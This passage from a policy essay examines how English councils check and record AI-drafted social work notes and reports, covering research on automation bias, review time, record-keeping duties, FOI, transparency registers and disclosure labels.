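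Other errors did reach the files. An interviewee had seen a child's record containing wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague had not proofread it properly. Bruff described drafts that dwelt on the weather or a pet when the important matter was the distressing arguments between a child's parents. Another social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

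Some social workers spent about two minutes checking their drafts for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Others checked line by line, and a few of those took so long that they saved no time. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's summary that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools but have widely differing views of how reliable they are.

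Most of the social workers were still enthusiastic. One said that AI had halved their workload, and another could see four times as many people a month. Some could finish work on time for the first time in years, while others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Many felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. A social worker who has listened properly may remember more of what the person said when she checks the draft, but she will have no notes of her own to compare it with.

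### Why interviews cannot give an error rate

Interviews are a good way to find out what kinds of error occur and how people deal with them. They cannot show how many errors get through, because social workers can only describe the ones they noticed. Incidents that become public cannot show this either.

No interviewee said that AI errors were getting into their own records, though some worried about their colleagues' records. We would expect this even if everyone missed errors at the same rate, since people normally correct the errors they know about in their own notes.

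The councils could not supply the missing figure either. Bruff found that their evaluations mostly measured efficiency, although a few councils had looked at quality in depth. One social worker said her team talked about how much time the tool had saved "rather than a quality aspect".

The interviews also do not show whether AI-assisted notes are worse than the ones they replace. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, suggests that careful use of the tools might produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own. That is plausible, and a council could test it by comparing both kinds of note with recordings.

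### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks policies that require people to oversee algorithms ask too much of reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 of these policies and identifies two flaws. The first is that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and automation bias persists even after training. The second is that the policies assume otherwise, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. Officials get a false sense of security, and reviewers are blamed when something goes wrong, even though they had little say in choosing or designing the tool.

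Green wants institutions to carry more of the burden. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human checks work. The public should then be able to review and approve both. He also notes that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (University of Michigan news item, *Green*, Hindi, 2025).

His warning about false security matters because the public cares a lot about human checks. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed 1,127 carers about a social care assessment. Some read that the social worker took notes by hand, some that an AI tool took them and the social worker checked the summary, and some that an AI tool took them, with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that opinions of the whole process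 were much worse in the last group. When the scenario included a check, the carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes on some measures, including transparency. If a council promises a check but leaves only two minutes for it, people will trust the process more than they should.

The best reply to Green is that professionals doing their own jobs may be better reviewers than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts realistic versions of their usual work found much weaker bias or none.

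Green himself discusses a case that supports the same conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child welfare tool to show staff some incorrect risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow the incorrect ones. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the county's records.

*Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, a study of 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias. But it tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so it would not have detected civil servants who followed bad advice from both equally. The participants also took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them unusually wary.

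I think that the reply succeeds for some council work and fails for the rest.

A social worker who attended the meeting is in much the same position as the Allegheny staff, because she knows things that the tool may have got wrong. An officer checking a summary of 412 consultation replies she has not read lacks that knowledge. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even where the counterargument holds, because a council that tests its tools can also test its reviewers.

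### Experiments with wrong suggestions

The experiment closest to council work took place in Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people claim benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance, most of them difficult. A control group had no help, and everyone else saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

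| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the less accurate chatbots helped caseworkers on average. But on the easy questions, which the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. So while some residents gain, others with simple questions get wrong answers that an unaided caseworker would probably have got right.

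The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions they scored only 65% when every suggestion was correct, although that was far better than the control group's 22%. So telling council staff to trust the tool less would not be enough. They might reject more wrong suggestions, but they would probably reject more correct ones too.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the results apply to people relying on what they already know. An officer who opens the policy manual should do better, but she may not open it. In the study, 37% of the caseworkers failed a simple attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention.

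The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's work and could correct its mistakes. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Officers will probably report fewer faulty drafts if they have to fill in a form for each one.

Some groups resist wrong AI advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, the cadets still followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for factors such as age and trust in AI. The cadets may have done better because of their training or because they were more careful people to begin with.

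People cannot rely on how confident they feel to spot AI errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants used ChatGPT to answer questions while describing their thoughts aloud. ChatGPT was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted its answer in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the correct answers they accepted. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to let officers skip checking a draft because it feels right.

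### Experiments with editing AI text

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied officials editing AI drafts rather than choosing answers from a list. The officials decide claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official writes to them with further questions. A language model suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the official could edit, delete or add to. The researchers randomly assigned the model's help on real past cases, and the state's quality assurance team rated the results.

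The officials liked the system, and the questions they produced with it were substantially better than those in the original case files. But officials in the trial who worked without it did just as well and took no longer. If Magesh and colleagues had compared the new work only with the old files, they would have credited the AI with an improvement that officials also made without it. The system may have made different officials' work more consistent, which would be useful in itself. The researchers used a model that could run inside the state's own secure systems, so a stronger one might have helped more.

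Doctors have had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, doctors nearly always had to edit the drafts, and many felt less burdened even though measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations, which found that errors and unnecessary details could make editing a draft slower than writing the reply. A council should therefore time its officers as well as ask whether they like the tool.

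*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Councils should keep a check that can reduce errors this much.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song and colleagues (2025) audited 50 AI-drafted notes and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who edited that draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced missed it. A single error is not enough to estimate a reliable detection rate, but new social workers may have the same difficulty, and they might also be the most grateful for a fluent draft.

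### Why some faults are harder to see

An officer can find some errors by looking at the draft, but others are visible only to someone who reads the source.

| Fault | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A court case that does not exist | Look it up |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A policy cited for a rule it does not contain | Open it and read the passage |
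| Invented statement | A client's suicidal thoughts | Remember the conversation or search the transcript |
| Softened risk | "Fell four times in March" becomes "has some mobility issues" | Compare the wording with the source |
| Omitted objection | A charity's offer to run the day centre | Read the whole source |
| Bias across many notes | Summaries that play down women's illnesses | Compare large numbers of notes |

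The faults near the bottom of the table may well be more common than those at the top. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study in which doctors reviewed 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Two contained invented details and 25 had omissions. Only one summary could have caused moderate harm, so most of these faults were probably minor.

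Song and colleagues found omissions in six of their 50 AI drafts. They then checked 36 notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same patients, and 21 of them left out the same item as the AI draft. So some of what a tool omits is detail that a competent professional would not have bothered to include. An officer still needs to know what is missing to decide whether it matters.

A softened risk is also hard to spot because the sentence may be true. If a draft says that a woman who fell four times in March has "mobility issues", the officer who visited her may remember the falls and not notice that the draft omits them. The next reader, who decides how urgently the woman needs help, has only the draft to go on.

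Reading a sample of the source helps officers catch common faults but not rare ones. If an officer checks a consultation summary by reading 50 of the 412 replies at random, she will probably notice that most people opposed the closure. Her chance of reading the one reply that contains the charity's offer is 50 ÷ 412, or about 12%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, she would have to read 392 of the 412 replies. She could improve her odds by searching the replies for phrases such as "we could run" or "instead of closing", although a search can miss an offer phrased in unusual words.

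### How much time does checking take?

Suppose a social worker has an hour-long conversation that would take her 45 minutes to write up by hand. With an AI tool, she needs three minutes to produce and file the draft, plus whatever time she spends on the review:

time saved = 45 − 3 − review time

An officer can read the finished note in two minutes. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, so reading the transcript at 240 words a minute takes her another 38 minutes. She could instead check only the 12 most important claims against the transcript, which would take ten minutes at 50 seconds each.

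| Review | Review time | Saved per note | Saved over ten notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Read the note and check 12 claims | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Read the note and the whole transcript | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

These figures are invented, but they show how two social workers with the same tool can honestly report such different savings. They also suggest that the compromise suits most notes, because it keeps three quarters of the largest possible saving and the social worker checks the claims most likely to do harm if wrong. She would still miss most omissions. For a note that will go to court, the two-minute saving in the last row may be all that the council should expect.

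A manager who plans around the first row leaves no time for the reviews in the other two. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to find out whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. In this example, even with the quickest review, a social worker saves only 40 minutes, which is too short for another hour-long conversation, even before counting travel time.

### Making the check more reliable

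Linking each claim to the passage it came from would make the middle option in the table quicker, because an officer could click on "no family nearby" and go straight to the relevant part of the transcript. There is less evidence that links help people spot false claims. In the first experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made people more likely to believe an AI system's statements. Those statements were all correct, but an officer might also trust a false statement more because it has a link, even if she never opens it.

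*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. With the existing display, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Before paying for such a feature, a council should ask for evidence that it helps people catch more errors.

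Links also start from what is in the draft, so they cannot lead to something the draft leaves out. A supplier could help by highlighting the parts of the transcript that the summary did not use. More easily, the officer could write down the five or six points she expects to see in the draft before opening it. This resembles the judge's advice in *Davis* that an officer should form her own view first. It would take her a couple of minutes, and it would work better for a meeting she attended than for replies she has not read.

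If the tool recommends a decision, its design can encourage people to think for themselves. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Some of the assistance was "evaluative", which generally means that it gave evidence for and against the options instead of arguing for one answer. When the AI was wrong, this raised accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with conventional explanations. The effect is large and the task is quite like choosing which housing policy applies, but the experiment would need repeating with council officers, who may have less patience for weighing options than the participants.

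Checking citations should be a separate job, because an officer who is also editing the prose can easily fail to check a reference that looks right. Somebody lists every statute, case, policy and figure in the report, opens each source, and records whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Looking up the cases cited in the Ayinde claim exposed the false ones. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, follow-up questions did not make participants more accurate.

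A high-stakes report, such as one on closing a day centre, should have a second reader. If two readers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In practice they will miss more than this, because the same errors are hard for both of them. If a quarter of the errors are omissions and neither reader opens the source, they will miss at least that quarter. The second reader should therefore read the evidence and note its main points before reading the report.

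Dumfries and Galloway has line managers look at records as an extra quality check. Morgan said they make sure each record is personal to the child or family and does not look as though AI wrote it. That could improve the tone, but a manager who was not at the meeting cannot tell from the style whether a statement is true. She might even be more likely to approve a false note if someone had edited it to sound human.

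A council can measure how well its officers catch errors by adding known faults to AI drafts based on invented or old records, then counting how many the officers find. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) shows why this is worth doing. The researchers paid online workers almost £800 to assess AI summaries, screened them beforehand and offered a bonus for passing an attention check that was meant to be easy, but only 24% passed. Council officers should be more careful than online workers, but a council would have to test them to know by how much. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the same check, so an automated check might catch obvious faults before an officer sees the draft, though the models were less dependable on subtle ones.

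Suppose officers find 28 of 40 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. If the same officers corrected 70 real errors in the past year, there were probably about 100 in total, and about 30 are still on file. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Fake court cases are easier to spot, so a test full of them would overstate the detection rate. The test should also include understated risks and missing objections, with separate results for each type of error. It should never use live case files, because a planted error that somebody forgot to remove would become a false statement about a real person.

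Reviewers also need protected time for checking. Parker argues that councils should set aside some of the time AI saves for this, instead of absorbing it all as efficiency. No experiment described here tested this directly, but the other remedies depend on it, since an officer with two minutes per note will not open the links or write down what she expects to find. A council could set a minimum check for each type of document, such as 12 minutes for an ordinary case note and a full reading of the source for anything going to court. It could then count the time this takes as work when deciding how many cases each officer can take.

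## What record does a later checker need?

Anyone who checks a report later first needs to know whether AI was involved, what it did and which documents it worked from. In late 2025, the Irish parliamentarian Mark Ward noticed "very unusual language" in replies from South Dublin County Council and asked whether AI had written them. The Echo's *'We do not use 'AI' to generate automated responses'* reports that, according to Ward, the council told him 25 staff used AI to generate content, including replies to elected members. After he raised this in parliament, the council denied using AI "to generate automated responses" but confirmed that Copilot helped staff to create content. Both answers may be true, but Ward still couldn't tell which sentences in the replies came from Copilot, or what anyone had checked before sending them.

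### What to write down

A usable record of an AI-assisted passage has eight parts. The table fills them in for the paragraph of the invented day centre report to the cabinet that contains the claim "a minority opposed closure".

| Part of the record | Entry for this paragraph | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and model version | The summary tool, its version and the date of the run | Whether the council had tested this version |
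| Prompt (the instruction to the tool) | "Summarise these replies on one page, including views on the budget" | The officer asked about the budget but not about alternative proposals |
| Source documents | 412 files, of which 31 are scanned letters | The scans contain no readable words, so the tool could use only 381 replies |
| Raw output | The one-page summary, saved unaltered | The claim about a minority came from the tool |
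| Human edits | Three sentences shortened | Nobody questioned that claim |
| Reviewer | The officer's name and the date | Whom to ask |
| Checks made | "Read 20 typed replies at random" | About 14 of those 20 people should have opposed closure |
| Reasons for accepting the result | "The summary matched the sample" | This is very unlikely to be right, so the officer has something to explain |

A later checker needs the tool's raw output, which is the part of the record people are most likely to throw away. It shows whether an error came from the tool or from the officer who edited the text. If the tool had written "a majority" and the officer had changed it to "a minority", the problem would be the officer's conduct, and the council would have no reason to stop using the tool. Running the prompt again won't establish what the tool originally wrote, because the output may differ.

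The eight entries make sense where a tool has selected, counted or weighed evidence. If it has only tidied minutes, one line in the file is enough. The officer should make the entries at the time and keep them, unlike the West Midlands officer who threw away his notes of the Dutch call.

### Background papers

None of the duties described below requires a council to keep all eight parts, but several cover some of them. Since the 1980s, the *Local Government Act 1972, Section 100D* has required each committee report to list its background papers, which the public can inspect for four years from the date of the meeting. Baines explains in *A strict test* that the papers must be available at least five clear days before the meeting. For cabinet reports, *The Local Authorities (Executive Arrangements) (Meetings and Access to Information) (England) Regulations* (2012) also require the council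 to put the papers on its website.

A background paper is a document about the report's subject. It must disclose facts or matters on which the report, or an important part of it, is based, and the author must have relied on it "to a material extent". The "proper officer", whom the council appoints for the purpose, decides whether a document qualifies. Published works don't count. The council can also leave out documents that would disclose confidential or "exempt" information. Exempt information includes many details about people's finances.

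The 412 consultation replies would normally meet both conditions, though the council would have to withhold some personal details. Whether the AI summary meets them is arguable. If the officer wrote her paragraph from the summary without opening the replies, she relied on the summary, and it seems to belong on the list. The council could argue that the summary was only an early draft of the report, citing *Davis*, where the judge decided that a marked-up draft was not a background paper. That argument seems weak to the extent that she used the summary as evidence. It would be much stronger for a version of the report that she had asked a tool to polish.

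A prompt is less likely to qualify, because an instruction such as "summarise these replies on one page" discloses no facts about the day centre. A prompt might qualify if she had pasted her site visit notes into it.

### The Druids Heath permission

Birmingham City Council faced consequences in 2026 for withholding a background paper, in a case that did not involve AI. The council had applied to itself for outline permission to demolish the Druids Heath estate and build up to 3,500 homes. Local policy called for 35% affordable housing unless a developer could show that this was not viable, and the council offered 11.4%.

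According to the High Court's *Consent Order* (2026), the officer report relied on a financial viability appraisal for affordable housing and for contributions to healthcare, sport and education. The council published only a short executive summary of the appraisal, which put the expected profit at 0.04% of the scheme's completed value against a target of 16.53%. Residents asked for the full document before the meeting. Councillors were told that the summary was enough, and according to Landmark Chambers' *Court quashes large Birmingham housing scheme*, the committee did not have the full version either. The committee split 6–6, and the chair used a casting vote to approve the scheme.

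Alison Parr, a long-term resident, filed a claim on 18 December 2025. Three weeks later the council conceded that the appraisal was a background paper, which it should have published. The usual exemption for financial information does not apply when a council can grant itself planning permission. A judge then quashed the permission with both sides' agreement, and the planning committee has to decide the application again.

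Failing to publish a background paper does not automatically invalidate a decision. The parties agreed that it did here for four reasons: affordable housing mattered greatly to the scheme, the officers' recommendations depended on the appraisal, several people had specifically asked for it, and Parliament had singled out applications that councils make to themselves as needing openness. The council conceded the point, so no judge ruled on it after hearing argument, and the case is a weaker precedent than a contested judgment.

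It is still a useful warning about summaries. A council would take a similar risk if it published a one-page AI summary of 412 replies and refused requests to see the replies. The first three reasons could easily apply to a day centre, but the fourth would not. The council might have good grounds for removing people's names and medical details from the replies.

### Decisions that officers take alone

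Delegated decisions come under two sets of rules, and Wild calls them inconsistent in *Recording and publishing officer decisions*. The 2012 regulations cover "executive" functions, which belong to the cabinet. An officer who makes an executive decision must write down the date, the decision, the reasons and any alternatives rejected. The council must publish that statement with any report the officer considered and that report's background papers.

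For planning, licensing and other non-executive functions, *The Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014* require a record of an officer's decision if the council specifically authorised the officer to take it. They also require one if the officer acted under a general authorisation and the decision grants a permission or licence, affects an individual's rights, or has a material effect on the council's finances. The council must keep the record for six years but the background papers for only four, so someone checking a decision in the fifth year may find the reasons without the evidence.

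Government guidance exempts routine administrative and operational decisions, and Wild says much of the rest is left to "common sense". He reads the guidance on non-executive decisions as excluding those that affect only one person. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the regulations, which expressly mention the rights of "an individual". A council that relies on the guidance may therefore record less than the law requires. It is a criminal offence to refuse, without reasonable excuse, to hand over a document that should be public, though Wild puts the maximum fine at just £200.

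Neither set of regulations mentions AI. An officer who records her reasons and the options she rejected can comply fully without recording that an AI tool proposed both.

### What residents can ask for

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to request recorded information that a public authority holds. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says that if staff use an AI tool for work, both the prompts and the outputs are subject to the Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. It can't refuse a request just because an output is inaccurate, but it should explain any doubts about accuracy. The guidance, from May 2026, "does not change the law", according to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*. Authorities can still use the Act's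 exemptions and cost limit.

The right covers only what the council has kept. Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal upholds ICO decision in Cawthorne v Information Commissioner pothole webpage dispute* describes a man who wanted to know why Essex County Council had changed a link on its website. The council had recorded no reason. In July 2026 the tribunal dismissed his appeal because the test is what an authority recorded and retained, not what it should have recorded. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the ICO accepted that the Home Office held none of the information requested about its use of ChatGPT. That does not prove that nobody there used it. Prompts typed into a personal chatbot account may be beyond the council's practical reach.

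Data protection law gives people a separate right to see personal data about themselves. Slaughter and May's *AI generated DSARs learnings from ICO guidance on FOIA requests* explains that this right applies to private companies too. A woman whose care assessment went through a transcription tool can ask for the transcript and the raw summary as well as the final note, if the council still has them.

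| Duty | Does it cover prompts? | Does it cover raw outputs? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background papers | Probably not, unless the prompt contains facts the author relied on | Probably, if the author relied on the output as evidence | The definition is settled; applying it to AI is argument |
| Officers' decision records | Only as background papers | Only as background papers | The required contents are settled; the rest is argument |
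| Freedom of information | Yes, if the council holds them | Yes, if the council holds them | The right is settled; the regulator's guidance applies it to AI |
| Access to personal data | The parts about the person asking | The parts about the person asking | Settled in principle; what counts as "about" someone can be disputed |

### The national register of algorithmic tools

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a government template for explaining how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. Completed records go on a public register. Central departments and their arm's-length bodies must use the template, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Other public bodies are "encouraged" to use it under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The government has said it intends to extend the requirement over time.

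Few councils have taken up the invitation. In June 2026 the list of organisations on the register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, included nine English councils (Barnet, Bristol, Camden, Dorset, Ealing, Leeds, Sutton, Warwickshire and West Berkshire), about 3% of the 317 in England. Computer Weekly had quoted a minister early in 2025 as saying that nine local authorities were opting in, so the number seems to have grown little. The whole register, meanwhile, grew from 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 155 by November 2026 (GOV.UK, *Document type*), and compulsion probably explains most of the difference in growth.

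Londoners may learn more about their council's use of AI from local media than from what the council publishes. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about AI in the 32 London boroughs and found local media stories about 16 of them, published strategies or similar documents in 11, and transparency records in four. Eight boroughs' published logs listed a total of 61 freedom of information requests about AI. They call the picture "patchy" and point out that London should be an easy test of transparency because its boroughs are experienced and closely watched.

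Even a complete register would be little help in checking a particular report. The standard is meant for tools that affect decisions about people or deal directly with the public. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a council website as one example. An office assistant that drafts the occasional paragraph might not need a record. Where a record exists, it describes the tool in general, not how it was used for a particular report. The record for Consult lists the model behind it, but a resident could not learn from it whether an officer had given the tool 31 unreadable letters.

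Spending records can also reveal payments to AI suppliers, because the Local Government Transparency Code requires councils to publish their spending above £500. But Miller (2026) reports in *Freedom of Information in the news* that the government is consulting until 8 February 2027 on abolishing the code. People could still request the figures, but Miller expects that relying on requests would create more work for councils and make the information harder to get.

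### Should the report carry a label?

Some councils want AI use disclosed on the document itself. Tunbridge Wells Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires a visible note on "any content generated with the assistance of AI". A sample policy from Socitm, a professional body for public sector technology staff, offers wording for a footnote stating that the document contains AI-generated content and that the author has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

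The case for such notes is strong. A councillor who knows that a tool summarised the replies can ask who read the originals, and a resident whose point is missing knows that the tool may have left it out. The notes also make it harder for an officer to imply that she read the replies herself when she did not.

Routine labels lose most of that value. The Tunbridge Wells policy covers AI features in email and office software, so on a literal reading almost everything the council writes could soon need a note. Readers will stop noticing a footnote that appears on every report, and they can't tell from it whether AI corrected a comma or summarised 412 objections. The standard sentence about review could make matters worse if officers paste it in automatically, because readers may then rely on a check that never happened.

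The courts have faced the same choice. The Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, issued its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). It rejected a general duty to declare AI use and recommended declarations only where the origin of the words or the analysis matters most, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Experts would declare any such use and give enough detail for others to examine their method. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) reports that lawyers' written arguments would need no declaration, but a named professional would take responsibility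 for them.

These recommendations are about litigation, but they would suit council reports well. A carer's quoted words are like a witness's evidence, so no tool should rewrite them. A consultation analysis is more like an expert's evidence, so its readers need to know the method. For ordinary drafting, the name of a responsible officer is enough. In the day centre report, a statement useful to councillors might be: "An AI tool sorted 381 typed replies into themes. An officer read 60 of them, and all 31 handwritten letters."

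There is little evidence on whether disclosure increases trust. The Government Digital Service evaluated the effect of transparency records on public trust in March 2026, but its update, *Working in the open*, does not give the result. The carers whom Meers, Leishman and Salter surveyed disliked AI note-taking most when nobody mentioned a human check. If people react to council reports in the same way, saying only "AI helped to write this" might reduce trust, while a specific account of the checking might preserve it. The council should disclose whatever the effect on trust, because residents have good reason to distrust an unchecked summary.

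### Why software cannot detect undisclosed use

Relying on a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, instead of disclosure would leave a council with awkward results, even if the detector were far better than early ones. Early detectors were poor, and OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, it had identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Those figures are too old to describe current products.

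Suppose an AI detector catches 95% of AI-written reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A council runs 1,000 reports through it, of which 100 are AI-written. The detector flags 95 of those and misses five. It also flags nine of the 900 that people wrote themselves, so about one in 12 of the flagged reports was written by a person. Real reports would be even harder to classify because many mix human and AI sentences.

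The main problem with detectors, even perfectly accurate ones, is that they examine only wording. If an officer reads an AI summary containing a false claim about a minority and then writes the paragraph herself, there is no AI wording to detect, but the false claim can still end up in the report. Even when a detector correctly flags a paragraph, the checker still doesn't know what the prompt or sources were, or whether the paragraph is true. Detectors might help staff pick reports for a closer look, provided staff don't upload confidential drafts to an outside website to do it.

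### Keeping logs without keeping too much

A checker would like the council to keep everything, but data protection law bars the council from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A full log of a care assessment might contain an hour of conversation about someone's health, money and marriage, along with remarks about relatives who never agreed to be included.

Retention periods can be short, even at the regulator. In its trial of Copilot, the ICO automatically deleted prompts and responses after seven days and recordings and transcripts after 21, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot (pilot phase)*. With the same settings, a council officer who summarised consultation replies three weeks before the cabinet papers came out would have no prompt or raw output left by the time the public saw her report.

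Officers can meet both aims if they separate what they used from what they only tried. The ICO advises authorities to move official information from the AI tool into their corporate records, with suitable retention periods, and the Tunbridge Wells policy requires staff to save any AI output used in a decision as a record. The officer can copy the final prompt, the raw summary and the list of sources into the report's file on the day she uses them, and let the tool delete her abandoned attempts. The file can refer to case records by number so that it doesn't duplicate anyone's medical history.

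Case notes are more difficult because the transcript is the best evidence of whether a note is accurate, but also the most intrusive record to keep. Suppose a note says that a woman's daughter visits every day, and in the second month the woman complains that she never said this. If the council deleted the transcript after 21 days, she has only her word against the note. But if the council keeps transcripts for years, it builds up an archive of private conversations that a hacker or a curious colleague could read. A reasonable compromise would be to send her the note promptly, give her a fixed time to correct it, and keep the transcript until that time has passed and any dispute is over. The council would need to set that period in its data protection impact assessment before it records any conversations.

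## Who inside a council can stop an unlawful decision?

In the day centre example, a colleague read all 412 replies and could prove that the cabinet's report was wrong, but he had no power to stop the cabinet acting on it. Two senior officers in an English council can suspend a decision because it appears unlawful: the monitoring officer, who is often the council's top lawyer, and the chief finance officer. Everyone else inside the council can only advise against a decision, delay it, or test whether the council's controls work.

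| Check | Formal power | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and finance staff | Comment on a draft report or refuse to clear it | Before publication |
| Monitoring officer | Suspend a proposal or decision that appears unlawful | Before or after the decision |
| Chief finance officer | Halt spending, or a loss-making course of action, that appears unlawful | Before or after the decision |
| Scrutiny committee | Question the decision-makers and ask them to reconsider | Before the decision, or in a short period after it |
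| Internal audit and the audit committee | Test controls and recommend changes | Often months before or after any particular decision |
| AI governance board | Approve or refuse a tool | Before staff use it |

Most of these people see the finished report but not the evidence behind it, so they depend on someone like the colleague to tell them that something is wrong.

### Legal and financial clearance

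Councils' own rules usually require lawyers and finance staff to comment on a report before it goes to councillors. Their comments appear in the report as a few paragraphs on legal and financial implications. A lawyer who thinks a proposal is unlawful can refuse to clear the draft, and the author will normally change it. If the author's director insists on going ahead, the lawyer can take the problem to the monitoring officer.

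She would probably catch the purely legal faults in an AI draft of the day centre report. She knows that the council must still meet each user's eligible needs, and she can look up any case she doesn't recognise. But the sentence "a minority opposed closure" would not make her suspicious, because consultation reports often contain sentences like it. To find out that it was false, she would have to ask how the officer analysed the replies and then read some of them.

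Finance staff might find one of the errors while working out the saving, because an accountant needs to know what care the 64 users will get instead. If she rings the nearby centre about its charges, she may learn that it has only 20 places and that the council will have to arrange something else for the other 44 people. But if she takes the claim about places from the draft, her figures will repeat the mistake and make it look more credible.

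A legal comment in a council report may cover very little. Brent Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Update* (2026), which went to councillors in February 2026, has two paragraphs on the law. They list the areas of law that AI affects and find no direct legal barrier to using more of it, provided that controls stay in place. They conclude that the recommendation has no legal implications, because officers were asking the committee "merely to note" the report. This adequately answers a narrow question, but councillors should not take it as confirmation that the rest of the report is accurate.

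Councils could make legal clearance more useful by asking the report's author which parts rest on AI-assisted output and who checked them against the source. The lawyer also needs to form her own view, because if she asks a language model to write her comments from the draft, it will work from any false statements in it.

### The monitoring officer's report

The monitoring officer's strongest power comes from section 5A of the Local Government and Housing Act 1989, *Reports of monitoring officer*, which covers councils with a cabinet. She must write a report if "at any time" it appears to her that a proposal, decision or omission by the cabinet, or by anyone acting on its behalf, has broken the law or is likely to. This includes officers' delegated decisions on the cabinet's functions.

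She does not need proof, and the duty applies whether a person or a language model wrote the misleading passage. It also covers maladministration, but only once the ombudsman has investigated, which will usually be too late to prevent the decision.

The procedure has five steps:

1. She consults the chief executive (the "head of paid service") and the chief finance officer, as far as practicable.
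2. She sends her report to every councillor as soon as practicable.
3. The cabinet must meet to consider it within 21 days of the date on which its members are first sent copies.
4. Nobody may take any step to carry out the proposal or decision until the end of the first business day after the cabinet finishes considering the report.
5. The cabinet writes its own report on what it has done or will do, with reasons, and sends it to every councillor and the monitoring officer.

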